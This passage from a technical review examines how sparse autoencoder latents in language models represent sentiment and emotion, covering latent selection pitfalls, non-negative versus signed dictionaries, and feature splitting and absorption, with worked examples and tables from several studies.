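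These latents respond to more than giveaway words. Shu and colleagues improved the models' answers by rescaling the selected latents, and the improvement was about as large when they excluded texts containing words or word pairs that closely tracked the labels. But they took all their measurements at the colon just before the model named an emotion, so some of the latents may represent the upcoming answer "fear" rather than the frightening event. This is most likely in the last few layers.

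Other latents are active when a prompt assigns the model an emotion. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotional labels. The study looked separately for latents that track valence (how pleasant an emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). For each, it took the 50 latents whose activity differed most within pairs and kept those that differed consistently.

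| Study | Model and layer | Latents per dictionary | Latents selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | seven Gemma and Llama models, every layer | about 16,000 (Gemma) or 32,000 (Llama) | 121 to 518 per model, all layers and emotions combined |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, layer 9 | 16,384 | 8,249 for English, 7,947 for Chinese |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, layer 7 | 131,072 | 13,107 for English, 16,886 for Chinese |
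| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, layer 17 | not reported | at most 50 for each of three dimensions |

The counts differ so much mainly because the selection rules differ. Wu and colleagues' rule assigns half of Gemma's dictionary to emotion in English, with 986 latents assigned to fear alone. A word like "scary" activates latents for its spelling, grammar and formality as well as its meaning, and the rule includes them all. Wu and colleagues accepted this redundancy because they wanted to cover every emotion thoroughly.

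They then trained decision-tree models to predict human ratings of valence and arousal from the latents, using 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Latents in the emotion sets of both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full dictionary, and better than latents in neither set. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. So the latents that emotion words activate contain information about pleasantness. But a predictor that can combine thousands of latents doesn't need any single one to track pleasantness, so this result is compatible with one sentiment feature or with many.

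### How selection can produce a tidy set

Latents chosen by their relationship to labels can look like an organised set when they aren't one. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents that have nothing to do with sentiment, each active on a random 20% of texts. A researcher runs 50 positive and 50 negative texts through the model and keeps the 50 latents with the largest difference in how often they are active on positive versus negative texts. By chance alone, each of these would be active at least about 22 percentage points more often on the positive texts, so together they would look like a set of latents for praise.

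New texts would expose these latents, because they would no longer activate more strongly on praise. Sun and colleagues' consistency check serves a similar purpose. But new texts from the same source wouldn't expose a latent that tracks another difference between the groups. If the positive reviews are mostly about restaurants and the negative ones about airlines, a latent for food will look like a latent for praise in every new sample.

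Matched examples reduce this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a text-to-speech model using a dictionary of 4,096 latents at layer 16. They compared emotional and neutral readings of the same text in the same voice and chose latents that were active in more of the emotional readings. Emotion still involved several latents, some of which were linked to pitch or to the brightness of the sound. This shows that a selection can return several latents even when the words and the speaker stay fixed, but not that written sentiment has several parts.

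The rule for selecting latents can also guarantee the result. If a researcher assigns to each emotion only the latents that are active for no other emotion, the sets can't overlap, so their separation is not evidence about how the model represents emotions.

The rule that Shu and colleagues used is subtler. They first discarded latents that were active on less than 1% of the texts, and kept those in the top 10% by average activity for each emotion. They then set each latent to zero and measured how much the score of each emotion word changed. If w is the change for emotion e, the latent's share for that emotion is

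p_e = |w_e| / Σ |w_e′|

where the sum runs over all six emotions. They calculated the entropy of these shares, which is low when one emotion has nearly all of the effect and high when the effect is spread evenly. A statistical model split the latents into a low-entropy group and a high-entropy group, and they kept only the first. Finally, they ablated the top latents together, trying sets of 1 to 30, and chose the smallest set at which the effect levelled off.

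This is a reasonable way to find latents for particular emotions, but it would tend to discard a general sentiment latent. Suppose a latent raises the score of "joy" by 1 and lowers the scores of the other five emotions by 1 each. The formula ignores signs, so every emotion gets a share of one sixth and the entropy is at its maximum. The method then discards the latent, along with any that simply make all emotion words more likely. Shu and colleagues found a group of latents with large, fairly uniform effects on all six emotions. Some of these may track sentiment, and checking their signs would help show which. The study is good evidence that models have latents for individual emotions, but it isn't evidence against a shared sentiment feature, because the method would have removed it.

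Even a perfectly validated set of praise latents doesn't settle whether sentiment is one feature or many. Latents for praise of restaurants, films and songs would all pass the selection whether they track the same sentiment feature or three separate ones.

### How concentrated the signal is

For individual emotions, a few latents per layer have a large effect. Shu and colleagues selected an average of 3.3 latents per layer for each emotion. For Gemma-2-2B, they selected a total of 121 from the more than 400,000 in the model's dictionaries. The table shows how many latents they selected for each emotion and how much the score of the emotion's name changed when they ablated one of them. A latent can count towards more than one emotion.

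| Emotion | Latents in Gemma-2-2B | Effect per latent | Latents, average of all models | Effect per latent, average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 10 | 1.354 | 33.6 | 1.040 |
| Surprise | 18 | 0.873 | 34.1 | 1.098 |
| Anger | 13 | 0.564 | 39.7 | 0.563 |
| Joy | 28 | 0.346 | 56.1 | 0.507 |
| Sadness | 33 | 0.236 | 56.3 | 0.378 |
| Disgust | 38 | 0.155 | 71.5 | 0.277 |

Fear and surprise have few latents, each with a strong effect, while disgust has about twice as many with roughly a quarter of the effect each. So how concentrated emotional information is depends on the emotion. The counts also depend on the dictionary. For the base version of Gemma-3-12B, the total was 170 latents with one sparsity setting and 437 with another.

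Adding up latents across layers overstates how many separate things they represent. Shu and colleagues ablated an emotion's latents at one layer, then restored the emotion's latents at the next selected layer to their original values. For fear, this recovered 73% to 105% of the lost score, depending on the model. Most of what the earlier latents contributed passed through the later ones, so a count over all layers includes much the same signal repeatedly. For disgust, the recovery was only 51% to 75%. The rest of its signal must have passed through something else, such as the reconstruction error or latents that the selection missed.

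When Shu and colleagues removed all of an emotion's selected latents at a single layer, the effect was small in early layers and large near the output. In Gemma-2-9B, fewer than 20% of correct answers changed at the earliest layers that had emotion latents, compared with around 80% at the last. Across models, fear was the easiest emotion to remove and disgust the hardest. Surprise was the second hardest, even though its latents had the strongest average effects. A model can therefore have a few strong latents for an emotion and still contain enough other information to answer correctly without them.

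They also tested at most 30 latents together and stopped where the effect levelled off, so their method could miss a few hundred latents that have tiny individual effects but matter in combination. The results show that a few latents are often enough to change an answer, but not that the remaining thousands are irrelevant.

Latents for different emotions also overlap. On average, 12% of the latents selected for anger or disgust were selected for both, and the two sets tended to be active on the same texts (a correlation of 0.48). When Shu and colleagues copied the activity of the disgust latents into the model as it processed texts about other emotions, the model often answered "anger". Part of the overlap may come from the events described rather than the model, since people who are disgusted by cruelty are usually angry about it too. The overlap shows that even latents chosen for their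 selectivity don't separate unpleasant emotions cleanly.

Disgust and joy may have many latents because they have several varieties. Shu and colleagues clustered the latents' activity patterns and read the texts that activated each group most. In Gemma-2-2B, the texts for one disgust group described people eating live worms and someone accidentally eating a bad pistachio, while those for the other described a soldier's cruelty and a man who neglected his family. Joy split roughly into shared experiences, such as a trip to an aquarium, and achievements, such as a place at university.

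The groups are not very clean. The "experience" group includes winning a race after weeks of training, and the moral disgust group includes someone spitting in the street. Clustering also returns groups whether or not natural ones exist, and the split appeared only in some of the models. The split is suggestive evidence that one emotion can be several features, but Shu and colleagues didn't ablate the groups separately to test whether the model uses them differently.

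### Steering with selected latents

Amplifying latents also tests whether they do what their labels suggest. Shu and colleagues multiplied the activity of all the disgust latents in one late layer by up to 16. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of an emotion's cases that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion. The average score for disgust across models rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, while scores for most other emotions changed little. But the result depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, multiplying by 8 raised the score from 0.49 to 0.62 at layer 27 but lowered it to 0.29 at layer 30.

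Amplifying the surprise latents made the model worse at nearly every emotion. These latents are often weakly active in texts about joy and other emotions, so multiplying them pushed the model to answer "surprise" when that was wrong. The ablation results alone would have suggested that amplification would help, since the surprise latents had among the strongest effects on the right word, but a latent can strongly promote the word "surprise" without reliably indicating that a text is about surprise.

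Wu and colleagues needed far fewer latents for steering than for prediction. They used a matrix factorisation to pick out the latents that contributed most to each emotion, which reduced the 986 fear latents in Gemma to 45. They then added the sum of the selected latents' decoder vectors to the model's activations and asked it to write sentences containing 400 emotionally neutral words. A separate classifier rated the sentences as more fearful, angry or joyful as the researchers increased the strength of the corresponding vector. In another test, Gemma responded to a moving painting with "This isn't art, it's an insult!" when steered towards anger.

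Wu and colleagues used an average of about 40 latents per emotion in Gemma and about 4 in Llama. Llama's dictionary was eight times as large, and they tuned the number of latents separately for each emotion and model, so the difference doesn't establish that emotion is more concentrated in Llama. The comparison shows that a few latents can be enough to change the emotional tone of a text, but it doesn't show how many the model uses to represent an emotion.

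Sun and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance on a scale from −10 to 10. In short stories, the intended valence correlated at 0.98 with the valence that a separate model measured in the text. Steering also changed how well the model did tasks unrelated to emotion. On reasoning, coding and mathematics, moderately positive valence raised the success rate by an average of 3.4% compared with neutral. An agent that had to plan, make decisions and use tools did best at a valence of −3, with a success rate 16% above neutral.

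They checked whether this was specific to the selected latents by replacing them with random ones. They measured the gap between the best and worst success rates on a logic test as a percentage of the average. For valence, the gap was 34.1% with the selected latents and 3.4% with random latents. They scale every steering vector relative to the length of the activation, so the random vectors changed the activations by just as much. The larger gap therefore depends on which latents are used, though latents chosen from a contrast unrelated to emotion, such as formal and casual prompts, would have made a stricter comparison.

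Replacing only half of the latents with random ones gave a gap of 6.6%. If the decoder vectors are roughly perpendicular, the mixed vector should still push about half as far in the original direction, yet it had less than a fifth of the original effect. Either the replaced half contained most of the important latents, or the success rate changes sharply only once the push is large enough. Removing the latents one at a time, and measuring the text's sentiment as well as the success rate, would show which is true.

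## One two-sided axis or separate positive and negative features

A sentiment direction has praise at one end and complaint at the other. A latent in a standard sparse autoencoder can represent only one of those ends, because its value can't fall below zero. A dictionary would therefore normally need two latents to describe even a single two-sided sentiment axis. We should expect separate latents for praise and complaint whether or not the model represents the two as opposites.

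### Why a latent can't go below zero

The limit comes from the last step of the encoder. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK differ in which positive values they keep, but all three set negative values to zero. In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) derived all three from the problem of finding sparse values close to the encoder's numbers. ReLU follows from a penalty on the sum of the values, JumpReLU from a penalty on how many are active, and TopK from a cap on how many are active. Each derivation also requires that no value be negative. Sparsity doesn't require this condition, and older sparse coding methods do without it.

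The decoder multiplies each latent's decoder vector by the latent's value z. In a standard latent z is never negative, so the latent can add a multiple of its decoder vector to the reconstruction but not subtract one. Suppose a model has one sentiment direction h, with strong praise at 3h and strong complaint at −3h. A latent with decoder vector h rebuilds the praise with z = 3, but it can't rebuild the complaint, which would require z = −3. The dictionary needs a second latent with decoder vector −h. In principle, the decoder's constant b could move the zero point to −3h, and one latent could then cover the whole axis, but it would have to be active on every neutral text, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Because z can't be negative, a steering vector written as a sum of standard latents can't have negative coefficients either.

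*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the doubling of latents on artificial data made from 128 two-sided axes. A standard dictionary with 128 latents roughly tracked the positive side of the axes and almost completely missed the negative side. With 256 latents, it tracked both sides well. A dictionary with 128 latents that could take negative values did about as well, with a reconstruction error within 0.1% of the larger dictionary's.

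Real models also produce such pairs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that Gemma 2 latents active on 10% to 50% of the data came in pairs with opposite decoder vectors. The pairs disappeared when the dictionary allowed negative values, so the ban on negative values had created them. But the finding may not extend to latents as rare as the Gemma-2-2B complaint latent described earlier, which is active on only about 0.1% of tokens. The paper also shows that the best sparse autoencoder for one-dimensional data has one latent if the data are sparse and two opposite latents if they are dense.

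If two latents are halves of one axis, their decoder vectors should have a cosine similarity near −1, and they should never be active on the same token. The latents for praise of food and complaints about service in the invented restaurant dictionary meet neither condition, because they are perpendicular and the same sentence activates both. Opposite labels are not enough evidence of a shared axis, since latents that people label "happy" and "sad" need not point in opposite directions.

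Non-negativity can at most double the number of latents, by splitting each two-sided axis into a positive latent and a negative one. If a dictionary has twenty latents for evaluative text, they could be pairs from ten axes, but non-negativity wouldn't explain why there are ten axes rather than one.

### Two descriptions of one plane

Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found one two-sided direction or only the difference between a positive direction and a negative one. They concluded that the distinction is not well defined. Their reason was that they had also found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. (They call it the valence direction, using "valence" for strength of feeling rather than pleasantness.) If x is this charge direction and y is the sentiment direction, then

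p = x + y and n = x − y

are a direction for positive text and a direction for negative text. We can also start from p and n and recover the other two:

x = (p + n)/2 and y = (p − n)/2

Let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), so that p = x + y = (1, 1) and n = x − y = (1, −1). Either pair, x and y or p and n, can describe every point in the plane.

| Text | In terms of p and n | Activation | Charge (along x) | Sentiment (along y) |
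|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong praise | 3p | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Mild praise | p | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Strong complaint | 3n | (3, −3) | 3 | −3 |
| Strong praise and strong complaint | 3p + 3n | (6, 0) | 6 | 0 |

The difference in means between strong praise and strong complaint is (3, 3) − (3, −3) = (0, 6), which points along y. The charge cancels because both groups have the same amount of it. Neutral text scores zero on this direction, halfway between the two groups' scores, as we would expect if sentiment were a single axis. But the line from strong praise to strong complaint passes through (3, 0), so neutral text lies 3 units away from it.

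The sentiment score doesn't show this gap. It is also zero for both a neutral text and one that mixes strong praise with strong complaint, although the two are 6 units apart. *TOPol* (2025), which searches for contrasts within individual topics, distinguishes directions of presence from directions of opposition. In those terms, a latent is at zero when something is absent, but an axis could be at zero because two things balance.

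The experiments with the film template couldn't have detected the gap either, since every adjective in the template was clearly positive or clearly negative. When Tigges and colleagues scored ordinary web text, neutral words filled the middle of the range. That result is possible whether neutral words lie on the line between positive and negative words or off to one side of it, in a second dimension.

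How opposite p and n are depends on the lengths of x and y. If x and y are perpendicular, then p · n = |x|² − |y|², and p and n both have squared length |x|² + |y|². Their cosine similarity is therefore

cos(p, n) = (|x|² − |y|²) / (|x|² + |y|²)

The cosine similarity between the positive direction p and the negative direction n depends on the relative lengths of two components: x, the charge they share, and y, the valence, which has opposite signs in p and n. With no charge component, the cosine is −1, and p and n are two ends of one axis. It is −0.8 when x is a third as long as y, and 0 when they are equally long, as in the table. When x is twice as long as y, the cosine is 0.6, and p and n point broadly the same way, even though a difference in means still separates positive from negative perfectly.

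Tigges and colleagues are right that no calculation can determine whether a plane really contains x and y or p and n. But whether sentiment needs a plane is a well-defined question. One dimension is enough if x is negligible. Otherwise, any single direction leaves out part of sentiment, and researchers can measure how much by including neutral text.

A sparse dictionary would usually describe such a plane with p and n, even if the model uses x and y. Training penalises active latents, and strong praise needs only one with p and n as decoder vectors, compared with two for x and y. A standard dictionary using x and y would also need a third latent for −y. A single axis and a plane can therefore both produce exactly two latents, one for praise and one for complaint, but the angle between the two decoder vectors differs.

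### Where neutral text lies

*Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp et al., 2026) measured where neutral text falls, using three collections of sentences that people had rated for how positive they were. EmoBank has 10,062 sentences from sources such as letters, blogs and newspapers. The second collection has 2,895 Facebook posts. The third, Fiction4, has 6,300 sentences and lines from Sylvia Plath, Ernest Hemingway, Hans Christian Andersen and Danish hymns, some more than 200 years old.

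In each collection, a sentence counted as positive if its rating was at least one standard deviation above the average, negative if it was at least one standard deviation below, and neutral otherwise. The difference in means between the positive and negative sentences gave a direction for each collection. The table shows the rank correlation between scores along each direction and the human ratings.

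| Tested on | Direction from Fiction4 | Direction from EmoBank | Direction from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A collection's own direction gave correlations of 0.66 to 0.70, and a direction from another collection gave 0.64 to 0.67. Hymns and Facebook posts have little in common, so this is good evidence that much of sentiment is shared across kinds of text. It isn't evidence for or against a second dimension, because all three directions could miss the same one.

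To look for a second dimension, Lyngbaek and colleagues compared the average positions of the negative, neutral and positive sentences. The three averages formed a triangle rather than a line, so the step from negative to neutral was not parallel to the step from neutral to positive. They subtracted the part of the negative-to-neutral step that lies along the sentiment direction and used the remainder as a second axis. On these two axes, the sentences in Fiction4 form a curve, with the neutral ones off to the side.

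The same calculation on the worked example gives a negative-to-neutral step of (0, 0) − (3, −3) = (−3, 3). Subtracting the part along y leaves (−3, 0), which is the charge that neutral text lacks. The curve could therefore be evidence for a charge direction like the one Tigges and colleagues describe, but this is an inference. Lyngbaek and colleagues conclude only that neutral sentences have some content beyond the absence of sentiment. They also find that stronger sentiment of either kind goes with higher arousal, so part of the second axis may be arousal.

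There are several reasons for caution. Three averages in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never fall on a line, so a triangle was to be expected. Neutral sentences could also differ in subject matter, for example by giving more dates and directions. The plot also rescales each axis separately, which hides the size of the bend. Lyngbaek and colleagues describe the cosine similarities between the steps as strong, whereas the two shorter steps in the worked example are perpendicular. The real bend is therefore probably shallower than in the example, with positive and negative closer to opposites.

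The study also used sentence embeddings from a 278-million-parameter model trained to place similar sentences close together. The activations of a model that predicts the next word may be arranged differently.

### Good news and bad news at different depths

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues from experiments on language models that they process positive and negative sentiment separately. Venkatesh wrote prompts in sets of three, with good, bad and neutral news about the same subject: for example, being accepted by a PhD programme, being rejected by it, or receiving an email about it. He then patched activations from the good-news or bad-news prompt into the neutral one, one layer at a time, in three Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The score was the average log probability of words like "congratulations" and "wonderful" minus that of a second set of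 words.

Patching had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the layers for the bad news and 53% to 66% of the way through for the good news. Venkatesh takes this as a sign of distinct computational pathways, reasoning that the effect of patching a single representation would peak at one depth.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the model could write both results to the same direction at different times. "Rejected" is negative almost by itself, but the model may need more context to work out that "accepted into my dream PhD program" is good news. The choice of words for the score is also a problem. The second set is "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry", and only "sorry" is clearly a response to bad news. The score therefore partly measures whether the model responds warmly or flatly, which is closer to charge than to sentiment.

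The prompts could also be used for a more direct test. Subtracting the neutral activation from the good-news activation gives an estimate of p, and subtracting it from the bad-news activation gives an estimate of n. If the cosine similarity between these estimates at the same layer is near −1, the model has one axis. If it is near zero, charge and sentiment are about equally strong.

### Latents that can go negative

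AbsTopK, from Zhu and colleagues, is one of two recent designs that remove the constraint. It keeps the K values furthest from zero, along with their signs. If the encoder computes 2.8, −3.1 and 0.4 and K is 1, TopK keeps 2.8 and AbsTopK keeps −3.1. Zhu and colleagues give sentiment as an example of a concept that standard dictionaries split, but their illustrative latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

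Their score pools results from 35 yes-or-no classification tasks on subjects such as professions, languages, and the sentiment and product category of reviews, so sentiment is only one part of it. For each task, they selected the few latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They did this at two layers in each of four models.

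| Model and layer | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, first layer tested | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B, second layer tested | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
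| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

AbsTopK had the best score in six of the eight cases, usually by a few hundredths. Some advantage is unsurprising, since a classifier with a fixed number of latents gets more information if each one can represent both ends of a contrast. The scores don't show whether praise and complaint shared a latent, because there is no separate figure for sentiment.

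Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with difference in means only on steering towards safer behaviour, not on sentiment. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, AbsTopK scored between 70.2 and 81.3 in four settings, and difference in means scored between 70.8 and 80.6. Difference in means scored higher in three of the four, by at most a point. Both scored higher than the standard dictionaries in every setting, and both preserved general knowledge slightly better.

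They also report that AbsTopK usually reconstructs activations more accurately than the standard designs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives another reason to allow negative values. A vector and its near-opposite are redundant in a dictionary, which makes it harder to recover a unique set of latents. The paper's design gave more consistent results across training runs than TopK, with lower reconstruction error, but it combines the AbsTopK rule with other changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to negative values alone.

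In the sign-aware design from Wieciech and colleagues, each latent is inactive within a dead zone around zero and takes a positive or negative value outside it. They tested the design on the residual stream and the outputs of feedforward networks and attention heads in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. None of their tests involved sentiment. A sign-aware dictionary with 16,384 latents, about 64 of them active at a time, explained from 0.8 percentage points less to 2.2 points more of the variance in activations than a standard dictionary twice the size.

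This is weaker evidence that many axes in the model are two-sided than it seems, because a standard dictionary of the same smaller size is a better comparison. Compared with that dictionary, the sign-aware design scored 1.3 to 1.7 points higher on feedforward outputs, 0.6 to 0.8 lower on attention outputs, and almost the same on the residual stream (+0.01 and −0.2). Researchers have fitted most sentiment directions on the residual stream, where the smaller dictionary did well with or without signs.

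### What a two-sided latent shows about the model

The two signed designs disagree about how much of a model is two-sided, even on the same activations. Wieciech and colleagues counted a latent as two-sided if it had enough positive and negative activity to measure each side separately. These are the shares for dictionaries with 16,384 latents:

| Activations | Sign-aware design | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
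| Pythia-1B, feedforward output | 28% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | 14% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | 48% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, feedforward output | 77% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | 32% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | 8% | 100% |

In SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, the share is 8% with one design and 100% with the other, so it depends more on the design than on the model. The threshold is also low, since 32 active tokens on each side can be enough. Among the 64 most strongly active latents at each site in larger sign-aware dictionaries, at most 12 had a weaker side whose peak was at least a third as high as the stronger side's. At half the sites, one or none did.

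The two ends of a latent may not be opposites. Wieciech and colleagues present a latent from Pythia-1B as their motivating case. At one end it responds to text about Parent Revolution, an education campaign group, and at the other to text about media companies owned by Rupert Murdoch and to corporate sales pitches. Another latent responds at one end to clause endings in expository prose and at the other to the middle of dialogue.

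*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model, with known features, that stored pairs of separate features at opposite ends of shared directions, which saves space. In one case, a latent's decoder vector pointed the same way as one feature and had a cosine similarity of −0.9997 with another. The latent was active on every sample with the first feature and on none with the second. Praise and complaint rarely occur in the same phrase, so a model could also store them as two separate features on one shared direction.

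If a signed dictionary had room for two latents but used one, with praise at one end and complaint at the other, that would still be some evidence that praise and complaint are nearly opposite in the model. If charge were strong, the praise direction p and the complaint direction n would be far from opposite, and one shared latent would reconstruct both badly. A shared latent along y would miss 10% of the squared length of each if the cosine similarity between p and n were −0.8, and half if it were zero. Almost every AbsTopK latent is two-sided, however, so the evidence would be convincing only if the same pairing appeared for praise of many different things or in several training runs.

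### Changing intensity and polarity separately

Steering could show whether the model uses charge and sentiment as separate features. In the worked example, adding x to strong praise moves it from (3, 3) to (4, 3). If the model uses x and y, the text should become more intense but no more favourable. If it uses p and n, the text should contain slightly more praise and a little complaint, because (4, 3) equals 3.5p + 0.5n.

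In the plane, steering along y from strong praise to strong complaint passes through (3, 0), which is charged but balanced, instead of through neutral text at (0, 0). Tigges and colleagues turned GPT-2 small's film review from positive to negative in small steps. The texts in the middle should have been bland if the model had a single axis, but heated or mixed if it had a plane, such as a review by someone who loved the acting and hated the plot.

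Du and colleagues steered Llama's tone while its sentiment stayed the same. Their experiment is the closest existing evidence because two of the tones were enthusiastic and restrained. But a restrained reviewer can still think a film is a masterpiece, and the experiment measured how well the tone matched, not how strong the praise was.

A stricter experiment would fit one vector for favourability and another for intensity. It would use words matched for strength, such as "superb" and "appalling" or "decent" and "mediocre", and include neutral words to fit the intensity vector. Readers would then rate the steered texts separately for how favourable and how intense they are. If each vector changed only its own rating, the model could control the two separately, and favourability and intensity would be the better description. If adding the intensity vector to praise regularly introduced complaints,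 separate positive and negative features would be the better description.

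## Whether the number of sentiment features belongs to the model or to the dictionary

For the same Gemma model, Shu and colleagues selected more than twice as many emotion latents with one sparsity setting as with another, so the count depended on the dictionary. A dictionary's size, sparsity penalty, random initialization and training text can all change how many latents respond to sentiment, as can the ban on negative values.

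Researchers have studied these effects using first letters, word meanings and other concepts, but apparently haven't studied them by counting latents for praise or complaint. The mechanisms are general enough to apply to sentiment, though the percentages may differ.

### Larger dictionaries

Feature splitting is the oldest known effect. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer model. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines a latent as split when narrower latents together activate on about the same inputs as it did, with little overlap between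 them. A latent for praise could similarly split into latents for praise of food, films and staff.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They took eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to see whether the reconstruction improved.

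Adding latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector) tended to improve it, so these latents supplied information it lacked. Adding latents with a close match tended to make it worse, because it already represented the same information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no close match among the 768 in the smallest.

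If a small dictionary has five latents for praise and a large one has twenty, the extra latents may capture kinds of praise that the small dictionary missed, or they may divide the same kinds more finely.

### One latent for two features

Some narrow latents are combinations of two features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although the model has only six features.

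The same can happen to praise. Suppose a model has one praise direction p and one film direction f, which are perpendicular and always have strength 1. The table shows how many latents are active over 100 invented texts, first with separate latents for praise and film, and then with a third latent for praise of films.

| Texts | Number of texts | Active latents, two-latent dictionary | Active latents, three-latent dictionary |
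|---|---|---|---|
| praise of a film | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| praise of something else | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| neutral mention of a film | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| neither | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 60 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, but the second uses a third fewer active latents. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. For example, a praise latent with the value ReLU(a · p − a · f) is active on praise of a book and inactive on praise of a film. The L1 penalty, which depends on how strongly latents activate, falls proportionally less. If decoder vectors have length 1, the combined latent needs a value of √2 to rebuild p + f, so the total penalty falls from 90 to about 72.

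The general praise latent is now active on only 10 of the 40 texts that contain praise. A researcher would find two latents for praise and might name them "praise of films" and "praise of other things", although the model has a single praise feature. A larger dictionary could add a latent for every subject that people often praise. The penalty favors combining features in this way, but a dictionary with only two latents has no room to do so, because it needs one for praise and one for film to rebuild all four kinds of text.

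Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a 49,152-latent dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. The vector for "Einstein" broke down into units for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's units, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

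These results show that many latents share parts, but not that those parts are the model's basic features, since the second autoencoder, like the first, has a size that someone chose and a penalty that favors combinations. It also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so much of what the latents contain may not be a combination of shared parts.

### Gaps in a general latent

When one feature implies another, the sparsity penalty can also keep the implied feature's latent inactive. "Superb" almost always expresses praise, so a model may represent it as p + s, where p is the praise direction and s is specific to the word. A dictionary could reconstruct this sum with a praise latent and a "superb" latent. But if the "superb" latent's decoder vector already includes p, the reconstruction is just as good without the praise latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024)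 call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

They proved that the penalty rewards it. Let δ be the share of the general direction that the specific latent takes over, from 0 to 1. If both features are present in a fraction q of inputs and the general one is present alone in a fraction r, the average L1 penalty is

q(2 − δ) + r

The penalty falls as δ rises, while the reconstruction stays perfect. In the proof, the specific latent's decoder vector can grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, full absorption lowers the penalty on "superb" from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so the incentive for absorption is weaker but remains.

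Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption by having Gemma-2-2B name a word's first letter. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, but the latent was about five times as active as the S latent usually was. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, ablating it had no significant effect, so the "short" latent had been supplying the letter information.

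They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. For sentiment, a latent could look like general praise in its strongest examples and still fail to activate on "superb" or "delicious". A researcher who ablated it might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a general praise feature. A count of praise latents would also leave out the latents for individual words that activate in place of the general one.

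A strong enough penalty can have the opposite effect and merge specific latents into a general one. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this happens for an idealised family of features. (Zhang also calls it absorption, though here the general latent takes over.) Suppose a review praises the acting, the plot and the music, and each kind of praise adds a component of length α to a shared praise direction. Three specific latents cost 3λ, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. One general latent costs λ plus a squared error of 3α², so it is cheaper when λ is above 1.5α². For k kinds of praise, the threshold is

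λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Zhang tested a consequence of this formula in dictionaries for Pythia-160m, using word families such as "fruit" with "apple" and "banana". The gaps between general and specific decoder vectors followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11 on families excluded from the initial analysis. A sparser dictionary could therefore have more or fewer latents for praise, depending on which kinds of praise occur together and how much they differ.

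### Different random seeds

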